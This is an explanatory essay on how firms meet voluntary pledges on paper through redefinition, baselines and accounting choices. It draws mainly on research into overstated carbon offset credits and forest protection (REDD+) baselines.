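# How firms meet voluntary pledges by redefinition, offsets and accounting loopholes

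## What a voluntary pledge consists of and how it can be met on paper

A voluntary pledge is a public promise by a firm or an industry that no law required it to make. Airlines promise to cut their carbon emissions, meat producers to stop using antibiotics to fatten healthy animals, and AI companies to strengthen their protections once a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. A pledge still counts as voluntary if a law later makes the firm keep it. Firms often make pledges where governments have done little. Wijen (2014) argues in *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields* that voluntary sustainability standards, which resemble these pledges, spread most readily where legislation, collective action and charity have fallen short.

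Some voluntary pledges change what firms do, but others lead only to paper compliance, in which a firm meets the wording or the reported number of its pledge while the outcome the pledge is meant to change moves little. The firm's report that it hit its target can still be accurate. The term covers managers who do this deliberately as well as those who sincerely believe that their number reflects real change.

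### The parts of a pledge

Nobody could check a pledge that says only "We will cut our emissions by 20%", because it doesn't specify what the firm will count, from which year, at which plants, or who will do the counting. A pledge that outsiders can check specifies eight things, and whoever controls one of them can often change the reported result without changing the actual outcome.

| Part | What it settles | How a change alters the report and leaves the outcome alone |
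|---|---|---|
| Quantity promised | What will fall or rise, and by how much | A growing firm that switches from total emissions to emissions per tonne of product can report a cut while its total stays level. |
| Base year or baseline | The figure from which the firm counts the change | An unusually bad base year, or a baseline that assumes too much harm, turns the same present figure into a larger reduction. |
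| Boundary | Which activities, plants, suppliers or products count | A firm that hands a dirty process to a contractor drops those emissions from its report, and the contractor goes on emitting them. |
| Definition of the category | What falls under the words of the promise | A farm that gave up antibiotics for growth promotion can give the same drugs to the same healthy animals and record the purpose as disease prevention. |
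| Measuring method | The instrument, test or formula behind the number | Air vents in a cigarette filter lower the tar reading on a smoking machine, and smokers can undo the effect by covering the vents or puffing harder. |
| Trigger or threshold | The level at which a duty begins | A company that raises the level escapes the duty at a degree of danger that would once have brought it on. |
| Consequence | What the firm must do when it misses the target or crosses the threshold | A firm that replaces "stop" with "review" can do everything it promised and carry on as before. |
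| Judge of compliance | Who decides whether the firm kept its word, and on what evidence | A firm that moves the decision from an outside auditor to its own staff can settle doubtful cases in its own favour on the same facts. |

A base year is a past year with a recorded figure, which anyone with access to the records can check. A baseline is an estimate of what would have happened without the project or pledge, and nobody ever observes that. Carbon credits, tradable units that each represent one tonne of CO2 equivalent avoided or removed elsewhere, are usually calculated against baselines.

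Suppose a firm emits 100,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, promises a 20% cut and changes nothing in its factories. If it can choose a base year in which it emitted 125,000 tonnes, it has already met the target. It can also meet the target by handing a process that emits 20,000 tonnes to a contractor and leaving a base-year figure of 100,000 tonnes unadjusted, so that it reports 80,000. More plausibly, it combines the two. With a base year of 110,000 tonnes and 12,000 tonnes moved to a contractor, it reports 88,000 tonnes, exactly 20% below the base year. Each step looks modest on its own, and an auditor who examined only one of them might find little to object to.

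A favourable choice of terms can still reflect a real improvement. If the firm's output grows by a quarter while its emissions stay at 100,000 tonnes, it emits 20% less per unit, probably because it has improved something. The firm has kept its pledge if the aim was efficiency, but has complied only on paper if the aim was to cut total emissions, which have not changed.

### Kept, broken, dropped or revised

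A firm keeps a pledge when the reported number and the outcome both change as promised. It breaks a pledge when the reported number falls short, whether or not anyone admits it. It openly abandons a pledge when it publicly withdraws it. A firm may also revise a pledge for the good reason that the old terms have become misleading. For instance, if it buys a rival's factories, it should add their past emissions to its base-year figure so that the purchase doesn't look like a rise in pollution.

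In paper compliance, a firm claims to have met its pledge, and by the pledge's own terms it has. This is hard to distinguish from legitimate revision. A firm that moves a threshold for its own convenience can nearly always give another reason, which may even be true, so telling the two apart requires evidence of the change's effects as well as the firm's explanation.

Firms can also avoid reporting whether they met a pledge. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) followed 1,041 firms whose emissions targets ended in 2020, using data that companies disclose to CDP, the largest collector of corporate climate information. They found that 633 firms achieved their targets, 88 failed, and 320 "disappeared", meaning that they had disclosed no outcome by 2021. For example, when 2020 came, the financial statements of Finnair, the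 Finnish national airline, did not mention its old target, and the company had set new ones for 2025 and 2045, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025).

Firms whose targets disappeared did not necessarily miss them. Jiang and colleagues think that some replaced the 2020 target with a more ambitious later one, and as a group, the firms whose targets disappeared cut emissions about as much as those that met theirs. But where a disappeared target concerned total emissions, the researchers could calculate the result from the firms' disclosed figures, and 63.2% of those firms would have missed it.

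Any paper compliance in this sample is probably among the 633 successes. Those firms reported larger emissions cuts than the 88 that failed, so the "achieved" label is somewhat informative. But the firms also supplied the emissions figures, which depend on the same boundaries and measuring methods as the targets. The comparison therefore can't show how many of the successes an independent measurement would confirm.

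Carbon credits, livestock antibiotics, "light" cigarettes and AI safety frameworks (the published policies in which AI companies state which capabilities are dangerous and what they will do about them) make useful cases because people outside the firms contested the claims and the disputes left a record. Cases chosen this way are good for learning how paper compliance works, but they can't show how common it is, because they leave out pledges that firms quietly kept and paper compliance that nobody noticed.

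### Decoupling, creative compliance and Goodhart's law

Several fields have identified parts of this problem separately. In sociology, the usual starting point is Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), which distinguishes an organisation's formal structure (its offices, programmes, stated goals and policies) from its day-to-day work. Meyer and Rowan argue that organisations adopt many policies because the society around them regards those policies as proper, and that doing so brings legitimacy and resources whether or not the work improves. Strictly enforcing the policies would interfere with the work and create a record of the mismatch, so organisations decouple the two, "building gaps between their formal structures and actual work activities". Managers inspect little and keep goals vague. In one of the paper's examples, hospitals treat patients but try to ignore information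 on cure rates.

Decoupling helps to explain how a policy can stay in a firm's annual report for years without anyone asking what it does. Meyer and Rowan expected less of it where outsiders can easily evaluate an organisation's output, because efficiency often decides whether such organisations succeed. They contrasted these organisations with schools and government agencies, whose output is harder to evaluate. They also noticed that organisations and their surroundings often redefine the output in ways that make it vaguer and harder to inspect. Their account fits less well when a firm has promised to meet a numerical target, measures it every year and does what its policy requires.

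Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, accounted for that case by dividing decoupling into two kinds. In policy–practice decoupling, the older idea, the organisation adopts a policy but does not carry it out. In means–ends decoupling, the organisation carries the policy out, but there is "a gap between means and ends" because the link between that work and the goal is unclear. They argue that means–ends decoupling is more prevalent and consequential, and that it makes organisations more complex, keeps them in permanent reform and often diverts resources from their core goals. The distinction is important for voluntary pledges because most paper compliance involves a gap between means and ends, whereas a firm that ignores its policy has usually broken its promise and may have hidden the fact.

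Wijen extended the argument to sustainability standards. When outsiders can't easily see what firms do or trace its effects, standard-setters worry about cheating, so they write concrete, uniform rules with strong incentives. These rules get firms to comply, but they cope badly with local conditions and tangled causes, and they discourage firms from using their own judgement about the goal. Closing the gap between policy and practice can therefore widen the gap between means and ends. The argument is theoretical, with standards as illustrations, and the evidence Wijen reviews is mixed. Some studies found that such standards had a positive effect, some a modest one, and others no effect or a negative correlation. The means–ends idea also hardly covers firms that look for rules they can easily satisfy.

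*When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem* (McBarnet, 2001) examines how taxpayers and companies respond to the rules on tax and company accounts. Taxpayers can comply willingly (committed compliance), comply under protest (capitulative compliance) or not comply. Those who can afford the lawyers can also choose creative compliance, which satisfies "the letter of the law while totally undermining the policy behind the words". For example, British employers avoided national insurance, a contribution charged on wages, by paying bonuses in shares. When the government extended the charge to any commodity traded on a recognised exchange, some employers switched to fine wine, which was not traded on such an exchange but could still be sold at once for cash.

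Another of McBarnet's examples combines a boundary with a threshold. British law in the 1980s required a parent company to include its subsidiaries in its accounts, and defined a subsidiary as a company in which the parent owned more than half the equity or controlled the composition of the board. A parent could set up a company, take exactly half the shares and let its bank take the rest. Each side appointed half the directors, but the parent's directors had two votes each. The parent controlled every decision, but the company was not legally a subsidiary, so its debts stayed out of the group accounts.

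Creative compliance explains why firms engineer their way around exact definitions, since a precise rule also makes clear what falls outside it. The concept is narrower than paper compliance because it requires intent and active legal work. It also assumes an opponent, such as a tax office, that can challenge the scheme in court, although McBarnet notes that such claims often succeed simply because nobody contests them. A voluntary pledge may have no such opponent, and the firm doesn't need to look for a gap in the rule because it wrote the rule itself.

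Goodhart's law came out of monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to guide policy by measures of the money supply, and each chose the one that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures chosen as targets. That year the British economist Charles Goodhart said at a conference in Sydney that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The remark later appeared in Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*. The better-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from Strathern's 1997 paper *'Improving ratings'*, on audit in British universities.

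Goodhart's law explains how a number that tracked an outcome well for years can stop doing so soon after a firm promises to hit it. The law doesn't predict how the relationship will fail or how badly, and it doesn't cover measures that never tracked the outcome. In his own later account, *Goodhart's law* (reposted 2018), Goodhart calls it a humorous, throwaway line that rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

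### Why this needs no deceit

The firm that makes a voluntary pledge often also defines its terms, measures the result and writes the report. Each of those jobs involves choices on which reasonable people could differ. If staff regularly pick the defensible option that looks best, the favourable choices add up without anyone having to say anything false. Changing the target, for example by choosing a new base year, is also often the cheapest way to meet it, because rebuilding a plant can take years and a great deal of money.

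*Faking It or Muddling Through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) provides some direct evidence on whether firms fall short of their policies deliberately. It covers 17 multinational corporations, comparing firms that carried out their social responsibility policies with firms in the same industry that mostly did not. It draws on interviews with 169 executives and 190 outsiders, including campaigners, customer associations and regulators. Where managers knew much more than outsiders about what the firm was doing, the gap between policy and practice tended to be deliberate and depended on what managers thought was in the firm's interest. Where outsiders wanted incompatible things, the gap tended to emerge without a plan, as managers interpreted the situation differently and each responded in their own way. Seventeen firms are too few to establish how often either happens, but they are enough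 to show that a gap seen from outside is weak evidence of bad faith.

The people who might object when a firm meets a pledge only on paper also have reasons not to. Goodhart observes that authorities often want to show that a target they set has worked, and so may tolerate manipulation. A campaign group that negotiated a pledge, or an official who praised it, could easily have the same motive.

Firms earn much of their reward when they announce a pledge. Jiang and colleagues found that media sentiment and environmental ratings improved significantly after firms announced their 2020 targets, and that the firms which failed faced no significant penalty overall from markets, the media or ratings agencies. If missing a target brings no penalty, a firm has less reason to meet it on paper. But the press reported only three of the 88 failures, and all three firms had admitted the miss in their own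 reports. In the days around the articles on Kraft Heinz and FedEx, the companies' shares fell by about 5.8% and 4.2% relative to what the researchers would have expected. Two share-price movements prove very little, but a manager who noticed them might well conclude that admitting a miss costs shareholders more than not admitting it.

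## How carbon credits are calculated and why many overstate reductions

A company that has promised to cut its emissions can buy carbon credits to pay for cuts elsewhere. A credit becomes an offset when the company counts it against its own emissions. The company's reported emissions then fall by a tonne for each credit, but the reduction is real only if the credit represents a tonne that was actually cut.

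*Are Carbon Offsets Fixable?* (Romm, Lezak and Alshamsi, 2025), a review of research on offsets, counts about 5.2 billion credits issued to date. Two United Nations programmes set up under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol issued 63% of them. The larger, the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), let rich countries meet part of their Kyoto targets by paying for projects in developing countries. The smaller, Joint Implementation, let countries with targets pay for projects in other countries with targets. Four independent programmes issued the rest: the American Carbon Registry, the Climate Action Reserve, Gold Standard, and the Verified Carbon Standard, which the non-profit Verra runs.

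### From project to retired credit

The programmes differ in detail, but a credit usually goes through nine steps.

| Step | What happens | Who chooses and who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A developer plans a project, such as protecting a forest or handing out efficient stoves. | The developer chooses the site and finds the money. |
| Methodology | The developer adopts a set of rules for calculating credits from that kind of project. | A programme approves the rules, but the developer can choose among programmes and often among methodologies. |
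| Baseline | The developer estimates what emissions would be without the project. | The developer chooses the data and assumptions, within the limits of the methodology. |
| Validation | An auditor checks the plan, including the baseline, before the programme registers the project. | The developer usually hires and pays the auditor. |
| Monitoring | The developer measures what happens, such as how much forest is left. | The developer does the work and pays for it. |
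| Verification | An auditor checks the measurements and the calculation. | The developer usually hires and pays this auditor too. |
| Issuance | The programme enters the credits in its registry. | The programme decides, and earns a fee on each credit. |
| Sale | The developer sells the credits, directly or through traders. | The buyer chooses which credits to buy and pays for them. |
| Retirement | The registry cancels the credit so that nobody can use it again. | The buyer decides when, and claims the tonne. |

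The CDM had the most elaborate version of this process. A developer needed four reports, approval from the host country and the CDM's executive board, and checks by two accredited auditing firms.

### The formula

The number of credits comes from a subtraction:

$$\text{credits} = \text{baseline emissions} - \text{project emissions} - \text{leakage} - \text{buffer}$$

Project emissions are what the site or equipment still emits once the project is running. Leakage is the emissions the project shifts elsewhere. The buffer is a share of the credits that the programme holds back in case the stored carbon escapes later, for instance in a forest fire. A wind farm stores no carbon, so it needs no buffer.

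Suppose a developer protects 10,000 hectares of forest that would release 400 tonnes of CO2 per hectare if cleared. The developer claims that without the project the forest would lose 2% of its area each year, or 200 hectares, releasing 80,000 tonnes. Satellite images show that it actually loses 0.5%, or 50 hectares, releasing 20,000 tonnes. If leakage and the buffer are zero, the project earns 60,000 credits a year for the difference.

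Now suppose that without the project the forest would have lost only 0.8% a year, or 32,000 tonnes. The project has then prevented 12,000 tonnes, and only 20% of its 60,000 credits are real. An auditor could confirm the area, the carbon per hectare and the 0.5% loss without finding an error, because the error is entirely in the baseline, which nobody can observe. Each tenth of a percentage point added to the baseline adds 4,000 credits a year. A buffer wouldn't help much. If the programme held back 20% of the credits, the developer could still sell 48,000 against a real reduction of 12,000 tonnes.

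### Why buyer and seller both gain from a high baseline

A high baseline benefits the buyer as well as the seller, because it makes credits cheaper. If the forest project costs $300,000 a year to run, the developer can break even by selling 60,000 credits at $5 each. With only 12,000 credits to sell, it would have to charge $25 each. Each credit counts as one tonne either way, so a buyer who only needs to report a number of tonnes has little reason to pay five times as much. According to an analysis that Romm and colleagues cite, the 20 companies that retired the most credits from the largest registries between 2020 and 2023 got 87% of them from project types at higher risk of overstatement.

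Auditors and credit programmes have little reason to object to overstated reductions. Auditors have developers as clients, and programmes compete for developers' business and earn more when they issue more credits. Under Joint Implementation, one firm audited the projects behind 78% of the credits, and its market share grew over time. In a random sample of projects it approved, 77% made implausible claims that they needed the credit revenue, compared with 12% for other auditors. This is what one would expect if developers sought out a lenient auditor, though it doesn't prove that they did.

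Buyers can lose if someone shows that the credits they hold overstate reductions. After critical research and press investigations, sales on the voluntary carbon market fell from $2.1 billion in 2021 to $723 million in 2023. But that pressure came from outsiders, years after most of the sales.

### Four ways a credit can fail

A credit lacks additionality if the reduction would have happened without the credit revenue. In *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024) summarise the largest body of evidence, which concerns wind farms. Chan and Huenteler compared 1,494 Chinese wind farms that had CDM support with others built without it, and found no statistically significant evidence that the supported farms were less financially viable. In India, Calel and colleagues found that developers had built wind farms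 without credits in less windy places, further from electrical substations, than some of the farms that received them. If the farms on worse sites were viable without credits, those on better sites probably would have been too. Wind farms earn most of their money from electricity, and credit prices fluctuate too much for banks to lend against them, so credits rarely determine whether a wind farm is built.

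Permanence is mainly a problem for forests. Carbon dioxide from burning fuel affects the climate for centuries, whereas a protected tree can burn, die of drought or be logged within a few years. Developers assess this risk themselves, and their assessment determines how many credits go into the buffer. Holm and colleagues used recent science to redo the assessments for 57 forestry projects under the Verified Carbon Standard, and found that the projects had received on average 26.5% more credits than appropriate risk management would have allowed.

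Leakage is hard to avoid when a project restricts the supply of something people still want to buy. Under improved forest management, an owner earns credits by logging less than the baseline assumes, but sawmills can buy their timber from someone else. California's programme deducts 20% for this, while Romm and colleagues report that published estimates for reduced logging in the United States support 80% or more. A project that avoids 100 tonnes of logging emissions would therefore earn 80 credits at California's rate, but at most 20 at the higher one. Most of these projects also claim a large cut in logging in their first year but deduct only the leakage averaged over 100 years. By one estimate, California's treatment of leakage inflates credits by a factor of two to five. Developers elsewhere often deduct even less. Of 86 forest projects in Colombia, Indonesia and Peru, 29 claimed no leakage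 and 28 deducted a median of 6%. The high estimates are also uncertain, because nobody can reliably trace a tree left standing in one country to a tree felled in another, but this uncertainty doesn't justify assuming that leakage is near zero.

Double counting happens when two parties claim the same tonne of emission reductions. Efficient cookstove projects earn credits because households burn less wood, leaving more trees standing. More than half of these projects operate in areas where other developers earn credits for preventing deforestation, according to Probst and colleagues, so both may be claiming credit for the same trees. The overlap alone doesn't show how many credits are duplicates.

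A company and the country where the project takes place can also count the same reduction. To prevent double counting between countries, the Paris Agreement requires a "corresponding adjustment", in which a country that sells 10 million tonnes of reductions to another adds 10 million tonnes to its own reported emissions. Researchers disagree about whether voluntary purchases need the same adjustment. Some argue that company and national accounts are separate systems, so nothing is counted twice. Others reply that if the sale helps the host country meet a target it would have met anyway, the buyer's money hasn't reduced emissions.

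### How much of the credited reduction was real

In the broadest assessment so far, Probst and colleagues estimate that less than 16% of the carbon credits they examined represent real reductions. They used 14 studies of 2,346 crediting projects and 51 studies of similar interventions that issued no credits. The crediting projects account for 972 million credits, about a fifth of all those issued. The studies had to include a credible comparison, such as similar land outside the project, households without the new stove, or the same factory before it could earn credits.

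For each project they calculated an "offset achievement ratio":

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{A \times I}{C}$$

Here *C* is the number of credits issued, and *I* is independent researchers' estimate of the reduction (baseline emissions minus project emissions and leakage). *A* is an additionality factor between 0 (the project would have gone ahead anyway) and 1 (it needed the credits). The forest in the earlier example has an *A* of 1, an *I* of 12,000 and a *C* of 60,000, so its ratio is 20%. Probst and colleagues then averaged the ratios within each project type, giving more weight to projects with more credits, and applied the averages to the credits the studies covered.

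| Project type | Share of credits that was real | Evidence behind the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying HFC-23, a refrigerant by-product | 68.3% | Waste gas records from a few chemical plants |
| Avoided deforestation | 24.7% | 48 projects compared with similar forest |
| Destroying SF6, an industrial gas | 16.4% | Waste gas records from two plants in Russia |
| Efficient cookstoves | 10.8% | 52 projects, including one randomised trial |
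| Wind power in China | 0% (no significant effect) | 1,494 wind farms |
| Improved forest management in the United States | 0% (no significant effect) | 106 projects compared with similar forest |

The reasons for overstatement differ a lot by project type. The chemical plants' reductions were very likely additional, since without credits or a law nobody has a business reason to destroy waste gases such as HFC-23 and SF6. But destroying these gases paid so well that plants made more of them. The Russian plants abruptly increased their waste gas when doing so would earn them more credits, and their waste SF6 output reached 85 times the standard reference value. Two CDM plants produced less HFC-23 in periods when they couldn't claim credits for it.

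In the Indian cookstove trial, researchers gave efficient stoves to 96 households chosen at random from a group of 187. Households with and without the new stoves used about the same amount of wood. Four in ten of those that received one kept using their old stove too, and some may have cooked larger meals. Most cookstove projects estimate use from occasional surveys, in which people may give the answers they think the developer wants.

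American forest projects are perhaps the clearest example of how landowners can earn carbon credits without changing what they do. The programme often set the baseline at the regional average carbon per hectare for that type of forest. Stapp and colleagues studied 90 projects and found that the enrolled land had already been logged less than average for decades, so its owners could earn credits for the difference without changing how they managed it. An average baseline attracts owners whose forests would have exceeded it anyway, a problem economists call adverse selection.

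The 16% figure has several weaknesses. The article's totals are 972 million credits, of which 812 million were not real, so about 16.5% were real and "less than 16%" is slightly too strong. The evidence is narrower than the number of projects suggests, because 1,966 of the 2,346 are wind farms in China and India, and the calculation leaves out the Indian ones. The figures for the two industrial gases rest on five projects in total. The calculation also leaves out the 51 studies of uncredited interventions, because it divides real reductions by credits issued and those projects issued none. Probst and colleagues use these studies as background, for instance to show that stove programmes rarely achieve the savings that credited projects claim.

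A bigger problem is that Probst and colleagues counted the reductions from wind power and improved forest management as zero because the underlying studies found no statistically significant effect. Failing to detect a reduction doesn't show that there was none, and these are two of the three project types with the most credits that don't represent real reductions. Even where researchers find an effect, its estimated size depends on what they compare the project with. Two groups that assessed the same 26 forest projects put the real share of credits at 10.5% and 18.5%, and their results for individual projects agreed only moderately.

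Other omissions probably make the estimate too generous. It leaves out permanence and double counting, and most of the underlying studies check only some of the remaining faults. The cookstove studies, for example, don't test additionality or leakage. For avoided deforestation, Probst and colleagues accepted the developers' figures for carbon per hectare, which another group found to be 23% to 30% above values in the scientific literature.

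The estimate is least reliable for credits outside the sample. No study of landfill gas, industrial manufacturing or carbon capture met the criteria, and researchers may have looked first at the project types they already suspected. Many of the credits studied are also old ones from UN programmes. The estimate therefore doesn't show that 84% of all credits are worthless. But the share of credits that represent real reductions would have to be several times higher than Probst and colleagues estimate for the credits they studied to do what buyers claimed, and none of the weaknesses above seems large enough to explain such a gap.

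### Are the faults structural?

Romm and colleagues call the carbon credit market's failures "systematic, deep-seated problems, which will not be resolved by incremental changes". Part of their argument is that a developer knows whether it would have gone ahead with a project without credits, but the programme issuing them doesn't. Even perfect monitoring of a project's emissions therefore can't keep out projects that didn't need the money.

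The UN's Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) had more oversight than any other programme of its time, yet a 2016 analysis for the European Commission found that 85% of the projects it covered had a low likelihood of delivering additional reductions without overstating them. Only 2% had a high likelihood. California designed its programme to avoid the CDM's problems but still issued too many forest credits. In 2019 Verra and Gold Standard stopped registering new grid-connected renewable energy projects in most countries, but they kept issuing credits for existing ones, and the Qatar-based Global Carbon Council accepted new projects.

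That is a strong record of failure, but it isn't independent of the 2024 estimate, which the review cites as main evidence. Nor does it show that every future reform will fail, which Romm and colleagues don't claim. They rule out most forest protection, improved forest management, renewable energy and soil carbon as offsets, but think the faults of landfill gas capture and some clean cookstove projects can be fixed. For the long term, they favour removing CO2 from the air and storing it for centuries or more. Removal depends less on a guess about what would have happened otherwise, but it still needs accurate measurement. Sleipner, Norway's large CO2 storage site under the North Sea, overreported what it stored by about 30% between 2017 and 2021 because of faulty equipment.

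The Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market (ICVCM), an independent non-profit, leads the main attempt to fix these problems. It published its Core Carbon Principles in 2023. It assesses a programme's general rules first and then each methodology, and credits can carry its label only if both pass. In *Carbon credits from current renewable energy methodologies will not receive high-integrity CCP®*, the council announced in 2024 that it had rejected eight renewable energy methodologies because they didn't test additionality rigorously enough. These methodologies covered 236 million unretired credits, 32% of the voluntary market, which suggests that the council does more than reassure buyers.

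By May 2026 the Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market (ICVCM) had approved 40 methodologies and found that 25 fell short, according to Eco-Business' *ICVCM approves another carbon credit standard, mangrove restoration rules as high integrity*. About 107 million credits could carry the council's high-integrity label. Verra (2026) announced two more approvals in August, for rice growing and landfill gas.

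Some of the decisions address faults that researchers had found. In *Integrity Council announces assessment decisions on Reforestation, Improved Forest Management*, the ICVCM approved an older methodology for improved forest management in the United States, on condition that developers deduct leakage properly and either check the baseline against changing conditions or claim only for carbon removed from the air. About 2.7 million of the 13.3 million credits already issued under it were expected to qualify. In May 2026 the council conditionally approved a revised methodology for renewable energy. Developers must now show that credit revenue makes a decisive difference to a project's finances and makes it viable. Many of the wind farms described above would probably have failed this test.

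The council has been less strict on cookstoves. Probst and colleagues consider Gold Standard's metered methodology, which records stove or fuel use directly, the only accurate one. ICVCM's *Assessment Status* lists it as approved and Gold Standard's simplified methodology as rejected, but also lists other cookstove methodologies as approved. Two members of the council's expert panel, one of them a former co-chair, resigned in November 2024 because they thought that forest methodologies the council had endorsed didn't deal adequately with overcrediting, additionality and permanence. In 2026 the council sent back a methodology for countries with large, little-threatened forests, asking for evidence that past emissions significantly understate likely future ones. A programme had already issued 58.4 million credits under that methodology.

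So far the label shows only that credits were issued under approved rules, not that they achieved the reductions claimed. ICVCM acknowledges that most of its approvals went to new versions of methodologies that had produced very few credits. The mangrove methodology it approved in May 2026 was five months old and had three signed projects. Amy Merrill, the council's chief executive, told S&P Global that labelled credits were scarce partly because large programmes wanted to move their projects to new methodologies before submitting them. Researchers will need several years of data from these projects before they can repeat Probst and colleagues' comparison.

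Stricter rules can also give projects fewer credits than their reductions justify. In October 2026 the body that supervises the new UN carbon market required cookstove developers to put some of their credits into a buffer in case the trees they claim to save later burn or fall. UA.News' *COP31 draft decision calls for review of UN carbon market rules*, relaying Climate Home News, reports that India, China, Saudi Arabia and many poorer countries worry that cautious assumptions will add up and leave projects with too few credits to survive. The EU, Switzerland and Senegal oppose lowering the standards. Probst and colleagues note that a newer methodology for cutting nitrous oxide from nitric acid plants probably credits less than the plants achieve, but the errors in the project types they measured were overwhelmingly toward overcrediting.

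## The dispute over forest protection credits

Projects that protect threatened tropical forest supplied two-thirds of the 227.7 million land-use credits traded in 2021, according to *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work* (West, Wunder and colleagues, 2023). The approach is called REDD+, short for Reducing Emissions from Deforestation and forest Degradation. The plus sign stands for related work such as increasing the carbon that forests store. A typical project pays for better monitoring of the forest and helps people nearby make a living without clearing it.

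A forest protection project earns credits for forest that its developer predicted would disappear but that is still standing. Lang (2023) reports in *Carbon Offsets don't address the climate crisis* that even Everland, a company that markets REDD+ credits, accepts that nobody can validate a prediction of what would have happened without the project. Larry Lohmann, who writes on climate justice, argues that it makes no sense to call any offset project additional or non-additional. Most researchers in this dispute, however, think that some baselines are much better estimates than others and that evidence can show which.

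### How developers set the baseline

Under the older rules of Verra's programme, a developer chose a "reference region" of forest, measured how fast it had been disappearing, and used a model to predict losses in the project area. The prediction usually stood for ten years. Developers could choose from several methodologies, and Swinfield, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits*, describe the four used by the 44 projects they studied.

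| Methodology | How closely the reference region had to match the project's exposure to causes of deforestation | How the developer could predict losses | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| VM0006 | Within 10% of the range in the project | Regression or historical average | 11 |
| VM0007 | Within 20%, or 30% for the area used to map risk | Regression, historical average or population growth | 15 |
| VM0009 | No defined requirement | Regression | 3 |
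| VM0015 | Within 10% | Regression, historical average or simulation | 15 |

The choice of reference region strongly affects how many credits a project earns. Take again a protected forest of 10,000 hectares that would release 400 tonnes of CO2 per hectare if cleared, and suppose it loses 0.2% of its area a year, releasing 8,000 tonnes. If the developer picks a region that lost 0.69% a year, the baseline is 27,600 tonnes and the project earns 19,600 credits. With a region that lost 0.41% a year, the baseline is 16,400 tonnes and the project earns 8,400 credits. The higher baseline is 1.7 times the lower one but yields 2.3 times as many credits, because the same 8,000 tonnes are subtracted from both.

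Swinfield and colleagues traced the reference regions of 17 projects from maps in the project documents, and found that the regions had lost a median of 0.69% of their forest a year. Unprotected forest that closely resembled the projects lost a median of 0.41%. With only 17 projects, the difference was not statistically significant, but it may be because the reference regions were easier to reach and already had less forest. In 82% of the projects, the reference region contained places more accessible than anywhere inside the project. The reference region for Project 958 in Peru was right next to the project, but was on average 13.8 hours' travel from a town with a healthcare facility, compared with 25.5 hours for the project. Forest covered 78% of the region at the start of the reference period, compared with 95% of the project when it began.

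### How researchers check a baseline afterwards

Independent researchers wait until the project has run for some years, then look for unprotected forest that shows what would probably have happened without the project. One way to do this, which West and colleagues used, is to build a synthetic control, a weighted mix of several areas that together resemble the project area more closely than any one of them does.

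1. They drew circles the size of the project at random across the same country and kept those under similar pressure, judged by how fast forest had been disappearing within 10 kilometres of the project before it began.
2. They weighted these "donor" areas so that the mixture reproduced the project's past forest loss and resembled it in other respects.
3. They tested the method by building the mixture from the earlier pre-project years only and checking whether it still tracked the project in the later ones.
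4. They compared forest loss in the project with loss in the mixture after the project started.
5. They ran placebo tests, which apply the same procedure to areas that had no project, to see whether a gap of that size could easily arise by chance.

If $D_j$ is the share of forest lost in donor area $j$ since the project began, and $w_j$ is its weight, the estimate is:

$$\text{avoided loss} = \sum_j w_j D_j - D_{\text{project}}, \qquad \sum_j w_j = 1$$

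Suppose a project area lost 2% of its forest in the years before the project, while one donor area lost 1% and another lost 3%. Giving each donor a weight of one half reproduces the project area's 2% loss. Over the next five years the donors lose 2% and 4%, so their weighted average is 3%. If the project area loses 2.5%, the project has saved half a percent of its forest. A developer whose baseline predicted a 6% loss would claim credits for 3.5%, seven times as much.

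The main alternative is matching. Swinfield and colleagues divided the land into 0.09-hectare squares and paired sampled squares inside each project with unprotected ones in the same country and type of ecosystem. The squares in each pair had similar elevation, slope, travel time and history of forest loss. They excluded land within 5 kilometres of a project, where displaced clearing would be most likely, and repeated the matching 100 times with different random samples.

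Both methods measure the comparison forest in the same years as the project. If a government cracks down on illegal logging, forest loss falls in both places and the project gets no credit. With a baseline predicted in advance, the project would be credited with that fall. Both methods can misjudge a project's effect if the areas differ in something the researchers didn't measure, such as what the land is worth to a farmer. A project can also push clearing into the comparison forest, which makes the project look more effective than it is.

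### What the evaluations found

In 2020 West and other researchers used synthetic controls made from private landholdings to evaluate projects in the Brazilian Amazon. Brazil introduced strong policies against deforestation after 2004, and forest loss fell steeply until 2012. Developers had based their predictions on the high losses before 2004, so their projects probably looked more successful than they were. This could have happened without deliberate manipulation, since a developer in 2004 might honestly have expected the losses to continue.

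Their next study covered 27 projects in Peru, Colombia, Cambodia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Tanzania and Zambia. None of these countries had seen a comparable national fall in deforestation after the projects began, so policy changes could not explain high baselines as easily. West and colleagues split the projects into 31 sites and dropped five that they couldn't match well. Six of the remaining 26 showed evidence of less deforestation than their synthetic controls: half of the sites in Peru, one of seven in Colombia, one of two in Cambodia and none in Africa.

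Public documents for 18 projects had enough detail to convert the result into credits. The developers had predicted up to 89 million credits by 2020, but West and colleagues' estimates supported 5.5 million, or 6.2%. The peer-reviewed version, *Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work*, appeared in *Science* in August 2023 and put the share at 6.1%.

Guizar-Coutiño and other researchers had published what looked like the opposite result in 2022. They compared squares of forest in REDD+ projects with similar unprotected squares and found that the projects had, on average, halved deforestation, to 0.2% a year compared with 0.4% in the unprotected forest.

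The two results are compatible. West and colleagues also estimated average reductions by region, of 0.22 percentage points a year in Peru and 0.20 in the African countries, almost exactly what Guizar-Coutiño's team found. These estimates were not statistically significant, probably because West and colleagues treated each site as one observation and had few sites, while Guizar-Coutiño's team matched a great many squares. But even if real, a reduction of that size is far smaller than the projects claimed. In Peru it came to 686 hectares a year per project, while developers had predicted an average loss of 3,661 hectares a year without the projects. A project can halve deforestation and still sell several times too many credits if its baseline was several times too high.

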